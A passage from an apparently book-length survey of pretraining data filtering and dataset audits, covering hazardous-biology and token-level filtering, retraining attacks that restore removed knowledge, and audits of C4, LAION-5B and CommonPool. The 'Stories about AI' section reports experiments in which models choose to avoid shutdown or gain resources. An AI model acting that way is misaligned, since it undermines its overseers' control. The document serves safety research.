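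The examples a filter learns from matter as much as the definitions. Reflection's engineers wrote instructions for a language model that judges web pages and tested it on a small set of pages they had picked by hand, so a few people's opinions about those pages shaped the filtering that followed. The model's kappa on that set was 0.82. It then labeled several hundred thousand pages, and a small classifier trained on those labels removed about 8 trillion tokens of English text.

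On the same hand-picked pages, FineWeb-Edu's classifier ranked a good page above a bad one only 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Reflection had deliberately chosen difficult pages, such as well-written ones on taboo subjects, and the classifier scores educational value, which isn't quite the same as quality. Still, a high score from this classifier, or from either of two others, is enough to put a page in K2-Horizon's top tier.

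Someone then has to set the threshold. In a test by Essential AI, a simple mathematics classifier with a threshold of 0.5 found 74.6% of the pages on known mathematics sites and kept 3.8% of the crawl. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 raised those figures to 98.5% and 47.9%. No formula determines which threshold is better. Before adopting a candidate rule, Reflection's engineers looked at the pages it would remove and the pages it would keep, which is probably as close as anyone comes to inspecting a web corpus.

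K2-Horizon's staff did something similar with a tool that displays random documents. They call this one of their most valuable practices and credit it with exposing many faults in the software that prepared the data. But it does not bring back human inspection of every item, because reading 10,000 documents would take about 450 hours and cover one in 775,000.

Engineers who use automatic filters can still reject data, and they have more power to do so than ImageNet's labelers had. An engineer can remove from the entire corpus any kind of document that a program can recognize, for any reason the developer considers good enough. The people who labeled the examples used to train a filter don't have this power, and they may never learn which documents were removed because of their labels.

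Machine labeling partly restores the record of how each document was judged. Essential AI and Idahl and colleagues publish a label for each document, so outsiders can dispute individual labels, as Tsipras and colleagues did with ImageNet's. But Essential AI removed duplicates and applied simple rules before labeling, so its labels cover only the pages that remained. To find out which pages were removed, and under which rule, an outsider would have to go back to the raw crawl and repeat the deduplication and filtering.

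## What filtering does to the trained model

Precision and recall describe a filter's effect on the corpus, but not its effect on the model. The model might still learn about a removed subject from the few documents the filter missed, or infer it from harmless ones. The direct test is to train models with and without the material and compare them. Each comparison requires training a model from scratch, so researchers mostly use models far smaller than commercial ones.

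### Removing hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens and tried to keep them from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They used the subjects of WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test written by experts, as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge.

Their filter has two stages. The first flags any document containing at least two technical terms from a list that a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on these subjects. The second runs the flagged documents through a classifier trained on about 198,000 documents, some of them labeled by experts. Running the classifier took 0.83% of the computing needed to train a model. For their strongest filter, O'Brien and colleagues left out the classifier and removed every document the word list flagged,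 which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final training stage that uses better text.

The word list was crude. When the team did use the classifier on the final-stage data, it kept 47% of the documents the list had flagged, so by the classifier's standard almost half of the list's flags were mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they preferred losing harmless text to missing text they meant to remove.

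The filter worked. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version of the original test, in which a model has to rate each answer without seeing the others. The team made this version because a model can get 46% of the answers right on the original just by picking the longest option. Filtering did not measurably lower scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

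The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models further. This test matters for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within several hundred steps. Circuit breaking, one of the best of those safeguards, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the team retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The same retraining did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

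O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps of retraining is still not much in absolute terms. It took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to do that could continue. The researchers think good text may be harder to get than computing time, since WMDP's makers spent over $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

Filtering offered no protection when the prompt contained the information. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. The filtered models did well when given the abstract along with the question, because they could still use facts in the prompt that they had not learned in training. Circuit breaking blocked this, but no defense or combination of defenses withstood retraining and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document can also read it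 without a model's help. This is less reassuring if the model can search through thousands of documents and explain what it finds.

The team published its code and models but withheld the documents it removed as a precaution. That is understandable, but safety filtering can then conflict with the demand for a public record, because a more complete record of what was removed is also more useful to someone looking for that material.

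### A third of the score above chance

Researchers at Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report that filtering lowered a model's accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points that they call a 33% reduction.

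The questions have four possible answers, so a model that knows nothing gets 25% right. Only the part of the score above 25% reflects knowledge:

$$\frac{(33.7 - 25) - (30.8 - 25)}{33.7 - 25} = \frac{2.9}{8.7} \approx 33\%$$

This measure is fair but sensitive to small errors. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy a margin of ±0.4 points. If those margins are independent standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 44%. The unfiltered model also scored less than nine points above guessing, so there was little knowledge for filtering to remove. The filtered model showed no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, prose and code.

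Their most useful finding concerns how they chose the filter. They compared several classifiers on documents whose correct labels they knew, and scored them by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions on what counts as harmful, which scored 0.96, followed by a much smaller model trained on labeled examples, which scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team tried filtering with the small model alone and with Claude as a second step. Filtering with the small model alone lowered the trained model's score on hazardous questions, but adding Claude slightly raised it.

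Chen and colleagues suggest two reasons why the winning classifier made things worse. Real web documents may differ too much from the synthetic ones used to test it, and harm may be hard to define in written instructions. The team had no labeled documents, so it generated test documents by having versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer exam questions, some hazardous and some harmless. The winning classifier was therefore classifying text from essentially the same model as itself.

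A developer who relied only on the classifier test would have chosen the wrong filter because of its excellent score. The team also read samples of the flagged documents and found that they contained the kind of information it wanted to remove. That supports the filter's precision, but two-thirds of the model's above-chance score remained after filtering, which suggests that the model also learned from documents the filter had let through.

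### Filtering words instead of documents

A long, harmless document may contain two sentences on a forbidden subject. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or discard the whole document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried removing only the tokens on that subject. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the closely related subject to keep.

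In one version of the method, the model still reads the flagged tokens but doesn't learn to predict them. This takes a small change to the next-token loss:

$$-\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1 \ldots x_{t-1})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other, so flagged tokens add nothing to the sum. A stricter version, called removal, also replaces each flagged token with a placeholder, so the token never appears in the model's input.

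Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted medical text. For each filtered model, they estimated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to match it. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the filtered model's computing if the filter removed whole documents, and less than 1/7,000 if it removed individual tokens.

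The factor of 7,000 deserves some caution. It presumably comes from extending the trend line well below the smallest of Rathi and Radford's models, which span about two orders of magnitude in compute, and predicting text is only a rough measure of ability. But the models scored about as badly as chance on two medical exams, and one of them wrote in a free answer that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. Their biology scores dropped slightly, and their scores in other subjects didn't drop.

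The 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't measure how much work it takes to restore the knowledge. To measure that, Rathi and Radford retrained their largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. Models trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to catch up as models treated with a leading method for making a trained model "unlearn" a subject. Models trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many, a much smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues found over their own baselines.

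These studies differ in their subjects, model sizes and competing methods, so they don't directly contradict each other. But Rathi and Radford chose the learning rate that restored each model's knowledge fastest, and the choice of retraining settings can affect the result. *DETER* (2026), a study of ways to make models harder to retrain, cites evidence that stronger settings can substantially reduce the durability that earlier papers reported. Claims that a model resists retraining should therefore be read as applying only to the attacks tested.

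### Labels that nobody wrote

Token filtering needs a label for every token, and no person could supply these at scale. Rathi and Radford derived them from another language model, using a sparse autoencoder to break its internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which respond to a recognizable theme. One version of Claude described each feature, and another sorted the descriptions into medical and non-medical. The researchers discarded unreliable descriptions, which left about 600 medical features.

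The labeling rule is mechanical. A token counts as medical if it activates at least two of these features four standard deviations more strongly than average. Neighboring tokens that activate any of the features then count as medical too, and this step repeats until no labels change. This is how "insert the" can get the same label as "catheter". Rathi and Radford say they chose these settings mostly by inspection, which is the closest the procedure comes to human labeling. They then trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labeled tokens and used it to filter the corpus.

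The classifier disagreed with its machine-made labels on about 11% of tokens. To find out how much errors matter, the researchers flipped some of its decisions at random and trained new models. Flipping 5%, for example, raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%. Small increases like this made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the error rate was already high.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold so that it removes nearly all the text on the subject, along with a good deal of other text. Large models can still learn other subjects from the remaining data, though somewhat less well. *DETER* also describes an alternative called SGTM, which concentrates what a model learns about a subject in a part of its weights that developers can delete later. SGTM can work better than filtering when labels are unreliable.

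Random labeling errors probably do less harm than the errors real classifiers make. If a classifier consistently misses one way of writing about a subject, such as slang or a minority language, the model still trains on a coherent set of documents about that subject. Flipping labels at random doesn't test for this kind of error.

### When models need to see bad text

In these experiments, removing text on a subject left models without knowledge of it. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on corpora with and without toxicity filtering, and found that the filtered models produced less toxicity but were also worse at recognizing it. Filtering therefore made them less suitable for moderating content or for filtering toxic text out of later training data.

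Quality filtering also made models worse at recognizing toxicity and made them write more of it. This surprised the researchers, but it fits Stranisci and Hardmeier's figures, in which flagged sentences survived quality filtering more often than ordinary ones. It is uncertain whether that higher survival rate explains the earlier result, because the two studies used different filters and corpora.

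Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added varying amounts of toxic text to the training data of models with about a billion parameters. Models trained on more toxic data wrote more toxic text at first, but their internal representation of toxicity was less mixed up with other concepts. This made toxicity easier to suppress by adjusting a model's internal activity while it writes. After this correction, models trained on some toxic data had a better trade-off between low toxicity and general ability than models trained on none.

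O'Brien and colleagues had to reconcile this with their success in biology. They examined models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. They proposed that filtering works on knowledge but not on propensities, such as a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests. Precise facts about a virus appear in few documents, whereas a model needs no special facts to be rude and can learn the words for an insult without ever reading one.

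O'Brien and colleagues make clear that this is a hypothesis, but Rathi and Radford provide some support for it. They trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary questions. They explain that such a model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. This doesn't work for toxic text, which consists mostly of familiar tokens and is toxic because of how they are combined.

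The document-filtered model did badly at the same task, refusing ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. So removing knowledge doesn't always make refusal easier. Token filtering also left the models poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer who wanted different rules for neurology and infectious disease would have trouble enforcing them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds that filtering is more effective against harmful abilities when it covers a broad domain of knowledge than when it targets a narrower behavior.

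The effect of filtering on an image generator can be fragile. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), filtering unsafe pictures out of the training data had a negligible effect on picture quality. The researchers then trained every model further on attractive pictures that their automatic judges had rated as safe, and each model produced more unsafe pictures afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues' models, by contrast, gained no hazardous biology knowledge from Wikipedia. An image model can presumably assemble an unsafe picture from what it has learned about bodies and poses, but few people could piece together specialist virology from encyclopedia articles.

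### Removing bad text or rewriting it

Developers can also modify harmful documents instead of removing them. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite harmful web pages so that they kept the useful information and explained its dangers. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which someone asks for help and gets a refusal. In some runs, they also inserted a special marker into harmful text so that the model being trained would learn to associate the marker with harmful content.

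The models had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 600 billion tokens. Some got the rewritten material from the start, some got it after training only on safe text for the first 20% or 60% of the tokens, and some got only safe text throughout. When the models generated text in the usual way, those trained only on safe text were the *least* safe straight after pretraining, meaning they were the most likely to continue a harmful request. The models that got the rewritten material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest.

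The best time to start depends on how the developer will run the model. It changed when a program used the marker to drop any draft that the model seemed about to mark as harmful. This method worked best in models that had trained with the marker from the beginning, probably because they had more time to learn what it meant. Models that started earlier also trained on more of the rewritten text, which makes the effect of timing hard to isolate, though safety didn't simply rise with the amount.

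Filtering seems clearly better at removing knowledge when it starts early. *DETER* reports that Rathi and Radford got weaker suppression when they waited before masking the flagged tokens. This makes sense if the model has already learned the subject by the time filtering begins. A delay may help a model develop good habits, but it also gives the model time to learn dangerous facts.

### Stories about AI

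Just as a model can learn virology from text about viruses, it might learn to be treacherous from text about treacherous computers. Training data contains a lot of such text, from science fiction to research papers on how AI could deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. They trained the first on ordinary data. For the second, they used word lists to filter out most discussion of AI and of menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining data. They trained the other two on ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's.

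The team then gave each model 4,174 situations, told it that it was an AI assistant, and asked it to choose between two actions. The bad action always had some appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the set of questions drawn from articles and podcasts, but none matched the set drawn from textbooks. The table shows the percentage of bad choices right after pretraining.

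| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 |

Removing text about AI clearly made a difference, and adding stories of good behavior made a much larger one. The evidence that stories of bad behavior do damage is weaker. The model trained on them made the bad choice 51% of the time, and choosing at random between the two options would give 50%, so it had no preference on average. The added stories also made no difference on the questions they didn't match.

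The benefit of the good stories lasted through post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them made the bad choice in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. After post-training, even the model trained on bad stories did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure made the behavior easier to correct, much as Li and colleagues found for toxicity.

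These results complicate the distinction between knowledge and propensities, because here filtering shifted a propensity. But filtering was less effective than adding good examples, and it meant losing far more text. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of the examples by adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining, and average scores on general tests fell by no more than 4 points.

These results all come from multiple-choice questions, which measure how a model expects an AI assistant to choose. They don't show whether the model would act that way during a long task. Adding text also makes the training data harder to inspect. Language models wrote the 14.9 million synthetic documents, which total about 11 billion tokens. At the reading speed assumed earlier for web text, one person would need about 573,000 hours to read them, so developers who use this method are shaping a model's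 conduct with text that probably no one has read in full.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and hacking

In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported a rare comparison of a large commercial model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with and without filtering. The model has about three trillion parameters, and Moonshot announced it as open-weight, with the weights to follow by November 4. Moonshot had noticed that the model was getting better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced this to security material in the broad data used midway through training and in the reinforcement learning tasks. It removed that material from both and kept the general programming tasks.

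Moonshot tested the effect on real, recently disclosed flaws. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The cuts therefore prevented 9.5 points of what would have been a 57.2-point gain, or about a sixth. They doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model is still capable at hacking, since it solves about four-fifths of the tasks.

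Hacking may be hard to separate from programming. Someone who understands a program well enough to repair it can often see how to break it, and the model kept all its training in general programming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unresolved question, with offensive hacking and defensive security as an example of abilities that may be too closely connected for filtering to separate.

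The cuts may also have come too late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need a large model pretrained without security text from the start, and no developer has reported one. I expect the overlap with programming matters more, because most of the increase came after K3, during training on data from which Moonshot had removed the security material.

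### What a veto on data can reach

Filtering training data comes closest to preventing an ability when the ability depends on specialized facts and the filter can recognize nearly all the text that contains them. Hazardous biology meets these conditions fairly well, but filtering works only if the model is used without a document or search engine that supplies the missing facts. A company that runs its own model can control this better than one that publishes the weights. Filtering had a modest effect on hacking ability, which a model can largely build up from ordinary programming, and filtering out toxic text can be counterproductive.

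Filtering seems well suited to models trained on genetic sequences, because databases usually record which organism a sequence came from, so a developer can exclude a whole category without judging any text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes filtering as the preferred safeguard for such models. The developers of Evo 2, one such model, left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms. Later training on those genomes can improve some of the model's risky abilities, but nobody knows how much ability the filtering had removed, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

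It is also unclear how these results carry over to the largest models. None of the experiments that trained models from scratch went beyond about 7 billion parameters, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 400 times that size. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse, because a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. It might also derive the skill from text that any reasonable filter would keep, or pick up a trait from harmless-looking data that another model produced.

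Filtering by one developer also does not limit other developers' models. Moonshot says it filtered its training data so that a freely available model would not extend what such models can do. It also reports that the rival open model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, higher than the filtered Kimi.

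## Audits of finished datasets

Filters let some harmful documents through and remove some harmless ones, and the people who run them may never find out. Auditors, who are often outsiders, look for these errors once the dataset is finished. They can't read billions of documents either, so they read a random sample, search for content they already know about, or have a program compute statistics on the whole corpus.

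### What a random sample can rule out

Suppose an auditor reads $n$ randomly chosen documents and finds nothing wrong. If a share $p$ of the corpus is bad, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$, the same formula as for the 100 documents from the Dutch corpus. At 95% confidence, the highest rate that remains plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%. Since $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small,

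$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{-\log 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So finding no bad documents in a sample of 3,000 shows only that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 documents in the whole dataset are bad. K2-Horizon has 7.75 billion web documents, so up to about 7.75 million of them could still be bad. The table gives the same calculation for larger samples, using the reading speed assumed earlier.

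| Clean documents read | Highest plausible rate | Bad documents that could remain | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 7.75 million | 136 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 77,500 | 7 working years |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 775 | 680 working years |

The bound on the rate of bad documents is the same for any large corpus, but the number it allows grows with the size of the corpus. If an auditor reads a sample of 3,000 documents from a corpus of 100,000 and finds no bad ones, the corpus could still contain up to about 100, which might be tolerable. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every bad document, which is optimistic when the auditor has already read thousands of harmless ones.

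Sampling works much better for common problems. If 1% of documents have a fault, a sample of 3,000 will contain about 30 faulty ones, enough for a rough estimate.

### Counting everything

C4 is a corpus of English web text that Google researchers filtered from a single Common Crawl snapshot. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) used programs to count its 156 billion tokens by source. The largest single source was Google's patent website. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, so machines probably translated much of their text. C4 also contained about 34 million tokens from US military websites. In a sample of C4's pages, servers in the United States hosted about half, and servers in India hosted about one page for every 29 hosted in the United States.

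The auditors also searched C4 for the answers to language model tests. For several tests of text generation, between 2% and 25% of the answers appeared word for word. A model trained on C4 could score well on those items by reproducing memorized answers.

Dodge and colleagues' most important findings are about text missing from C4. They rebuilt the corpus without filtering out documents that contained forbidden words, then compared the two versions. The filter had removed about 30 million documents, which made up 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, presumably because a longer document is more likely to contain a forbidden word. A program sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by topic. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the sample, were mostly sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

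The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. These figures are rough because the program that identified the dialects was trained on tweets, but the gap is too large to dismiss. Measuring it required the removed documents as well as the finished corpus.

Google had already trained the language models T5 and Switch Transformer on C4, so the audit came too late to affect what they learned. Dodge and colleagues recommended against filtering with word lists and published C4 both with and without the word-list filter, so later developers could choose between them.

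Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues extended this approach to ten corpora totaling 35 terabytes in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023). They found that about half the documents in RedPajama, an open imitation of the training data for Meta's Llama, were duplicates. One notice telling visitors to register before logging in appeared 1.8 million times in a version of OSCAR, the web crawl that BigScience also used for BLOOM.

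Some faults are visible only in statistics for the whole dataset. Nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile were exactly 8,194 characters long, because someone had cut a collection of mathematics exercises to that length. Someone reading just one of these documents would have had no reason to find its length odd.

To count personal details, the auditors searched for text that looks like email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, and checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. Every email address they checked in RedPajama was real, but only 7% of the phone number matches they checked in a set of image captions were. These checks measure precision but not recall, and the search would miss, for example, email addresses that people write out in words to avoid spam.

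The audit came too late for most of the ten corpora, because developers had already trained models on them or on closely related ones. But one group was still building a new corpus, Dolma, and used the results to improve it. For example, the audit exposed a bug in the software that removed duplicates from Dolma.

### Searching for suspected content

In 2021 LAION, a German non-profit, released LAION-400M, a list of about 414 million links to web pictures with their captions. The release included a search page. For *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe used it to search for ordinary words such as "big", "aunty" and "Nigerian" and got pornography, including explicit images of rape.

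The search program chose which pictures to display, which might partly explain the results. Birhane and colleagues therefore searched the captions directly. Of the 34,516 entries whose captions contained "Desi", a word for people from South Asia, 11,782 (34%) had a term from the researchers' list of sexual words in the caption or web address. LAION's own program had marked only 164 of these as unsafe.

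That 34% may be much too high, because the list included "hot", which also occurs in "photo", a common word in the addresses of pictures. The same problem weakens the comparison with LAION's program, which may have been right about many of the entries. The explicit pictures are not in doubt, because the researchers saw them.

Birhane and colleagues also found a flaw in how LAION had selected its pictures. LAION used CLIP to score how well each caption matched its picture and kept pairs that scored at least 0.3. The researchers tested this scoring on a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins. A caption describing her as an astronaut scored 0.28, and one describing her as a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31, so LAION's rule would have rejected the accurate caption and kept the sexist one. They chose this example to illustrate the flaw, so it doesn't establish how often such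 errors happen.

LAION estimated that every $5,000 in donations would pay for another billion image-text pairs. Checking them costs far more. Birhane and colleagues also describe nausea and headaches from looking through the pictures.

After the audit, LAION went on to release LAION-5B in 2022, which was 14 times as large as LAION-400M. According to *AI image training dataset found to include child sexual abuse imagery* (2023), Google trained the first version of its image generator Imagen on LAION-400M but released that version only for research, and did not use LAION's data for later versions.

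### Illegal images in LAION-5B

In September 2023, another researcher told David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory that a public dataset might contain images of child sexual abuse. The researcher had noticed suspicious keywords in the image descriptions (Fortune, 2023). Thiel could not inspect a sample because most American institutions may not legally view such images, even to verify them.

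Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched for abuse images using hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Child-protection organizations keep lists of hashes of known abuse images. A cryptographic hash identifies only exact copies, while a perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays nearly the same when someone resizes or slightly alters a picture. Thiel combined both kinds with classifiers and with searches for pictures similar to those already found. Classifiers and similarity searches can find images that are on no list, and outside organizations then verified many of the new candidates.

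Thiel examined more than 32 million entries and validated 1,008 images, according to The Register's *Child Sexual Abuse Material Taints Image Generators* (2023). In his report, he called this number "a significant undercount". Even the 2,236 suspected links that LAION later removed were only about 1 in 2.6 million of the dataset's entries. A random sample of 100,000 pictures would have had a 4% chance of containing any of them.

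LAION withdrew the dataset on December 19, 2023, and asked everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it. LAION (2024) complains that it heard about the findings from the press, a day before Thiel published them, and so lost weeks it could have used to remove the links. The complaint is reasonable, since security researchers normally warn the affected organization first. But LAION had acknowledged that illegal material might remain in the dataset. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes a reply about such data from LAION's Discord chat server: "there's no guarantee all of them are out."

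### A cleaned version

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. It had computed a hash of every picture in early 2023 to protect users against tampering. It could therefore compare these hashes with 16.2 million from British and Canadian child-protection organizations, plus others from Thiel, without opening the pictures. It removed the 2,236 links that matched, more than half of which were probably dead by then.

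LAION's upper bound of 2,236 covers only images that the organizations had already listed. LAION also used exact hashes, so it would have missed a resized copy of a listed image unless that copy had its own entry. The original dataset could therefore have contained more illegal images, as Thiel thought.

Most of the matches had scored above 0.99 on LAION's own classifier for unsafe pictures. For the new version, LAION removed pictures that scored above 0.95 and also had suspicious words in their text. This rule removes about 65 million pictures, only 1.1% of the dataset. If LAION had applied it in 2022, it would probably have kept out many of the illegal images.

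Because the new version of LAION-5B leaves out millions of links, someone with an old copy can compare the two and delete the links that were removed without learning which of them were illegal. A list of only the 2,236 links would have been a guide to illegal material.

None of this changed the Stable Diffusion image generators, which developers had already trained on parts of LAION-5B. Stability AI, the company behind them, said it had filtered the data first, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). Thiel recommended that websites stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download, Fortune reported, but he could not make them do so.

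### Résumés and faces in CommonPool

CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion links to captioned pictures, appeared in 2023 as a successor to LAION-5B. Its creators removed pictures and captions that their filters flagged as unsafe, and their download program blurs faces unless the user turns this off. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) combined a random sample with searches to check how much personal information was left.

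Researchers took a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries. A program read the text in the pictures and picked out those with words such as "resume" or "cover letter". The researchers looked at the 3,634 of these pictures that they could still download and found 805 that seemed to be real job applications. For 168 of the applications, they identified the applicant online, usually on LinkedIn, from at least three matching details. They estimate that the whole dataset contains between 136,000 and 200,000 applications whose applicants can be identified this way. Some of the applications they found disclosed a disability, a religion or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

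That is a minimum, because the search missed résumés without those words and covered mainly English. These 168 were 1 in 76,000 of the sampled entries, so someone who looked at 3,000 random pictures would most likely have seen none. The researchers also found credit cards, passports and children's birth certificates.

To look for missed faces, the researchers ran a second detection program on 100,000 random pictures. It detected faces in 1,445 pictures where the creators' program had found none, and the researchers confirmed human faces in 854 of them. This implies that between 100 and 119 million pictures in CommonPool show faces that the download program doesn't blur. Most of those faces are tiny, so recognizing the person would often be difficult.

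When the team downloaded its sample in April 2025, 21% of the links no longer worked. In about a fifth of those cases the website refused access. The auditors could not examine the pictures behind those links, but a developer who downloaded CommonPool in 2023 could have trained on all of them, including some that their owners have since taken down.

Nobody outside the companies knows which commercial models were trained on CommonPool. Users have downloaded it and related datasets 2.2 million times. Its creators meant it for academic research, but the license on their list of links doesn't forbid commercial use. Hong and colleagues found no legal mechanism for removing the pictures from existing copies or from models already trained on them.

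### Why open datasets get the criticism

All of these auditors studied public datasets because they couldn't study private ones. Elazar and colleagues note that the developers of GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 disclosed little about the sources, size or contents of their training data. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether that data was better or worse than LAION's.

LAION built LAION-400M as an open substitute for the private dataset that OpenAI used to train CLIP. Birhane and colleagues could search LAION-400M for pornography, but they had only indirect evidence about OpenAI's dataset, such as a unit inside CLIP that suggested the model had trained on explicit pictures. Most of the criticism went to LAION, which had made its dataset open to inspection.

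LAION argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them and report problems. Its own history supports this, since Thiel could find the illegal images only because LAION had published the links. Birhane and colleagues also credit LAION with letting outsiders see the kind of data that large companies keep hidden.

But publishing a dataset also creates risks. LAION's search page, which helped people find pictures of themselves, could also help a stalker. CommonPool's list gives the position of every detected face so that the download program can blur it, but the same coordinates let a user extract the faces. Recalling a public dataset is also hard. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that no central authority hosts the actual pictures in datasets like LAION's. When someone found their private medical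 photographs in LAION-5B and wanted them removed, a LAION developer replied that the website hosting them was responsible.

Restricted access is a possible compromise. Birhane and colleagues suggested non-commercial licenses limited to research, and LAION now asks people who want Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and purpose. Auditors can still get the data and casual misuse is harder, but these restrictions don't affect older copies.

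Developers still have an incentive to keep their datasets secret. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs could make developers even less open, for fear of legal trouble, unless the law requires disclosure. Withdrawing a dataset can also prevent further audits while models trained on it stay in use. The creators of BookCorpus stopped distributing it, so Bandy and Vincent needed a security hole to get the original files. Others have since rebuilt the collection from the same website, with 17,868 books, but an audit of the new version would not show which files BERT was trained on.

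### What an auditor can do that a labeler couldn't

ImageNet's labelers saw each picture before any model learned from it, but they could say only whether it matched a given word. Auditors choose their own questions, so Dodge and colleagues could ask whose English was missing from C4, and Birhane and colleagues could object to the practice of collecting captions from the web without checking them. Auditors also publish their reasons, whereas ImageNet recorded a labeler's objection as a single "no" vote, if at all.

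Auditors can't stop people from using a dataset, however. After their 2019 review, ImageNet's own builders recommended removing most of the categories for people. Birhane and colleagues found that Google was still training new models on the complete dataset in 2021, and that a major contest explicitly allowed contestants to use models trained on it. Outside auditors can expect to have even less influence than a dataset's builders.

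LAION's withdrawals come closest to a refusal, though LAION probably acted more because of the law than because of the auditors' authority. Birhane and colleagues reported pornography and images of rape in LAION-400M in 2021, but LAION kept distributing it. LAION took down both LAION-400M and LAION-5B only after Thiel had found images that are a crime to possess, as 404 Media reported.

Hong and colleagues conclude that testing the cleaning tools before release would protect people better than auditing the dataset afterwards. CommonPool's creators had run such a test and found that their face detector had a recall of about 90.5%, so it missed roughly one face in ten. About a fifth of the pictures, some 2.4 billion, contain faces, so the creators could have predicted that well over a hundred million would have a face left unblurred. They chose the detector anyway, perhaps because it was free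 and fast, and warned users that the dataset very likely contained sensitive data.

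## Tracing a model's behavior back to its training data

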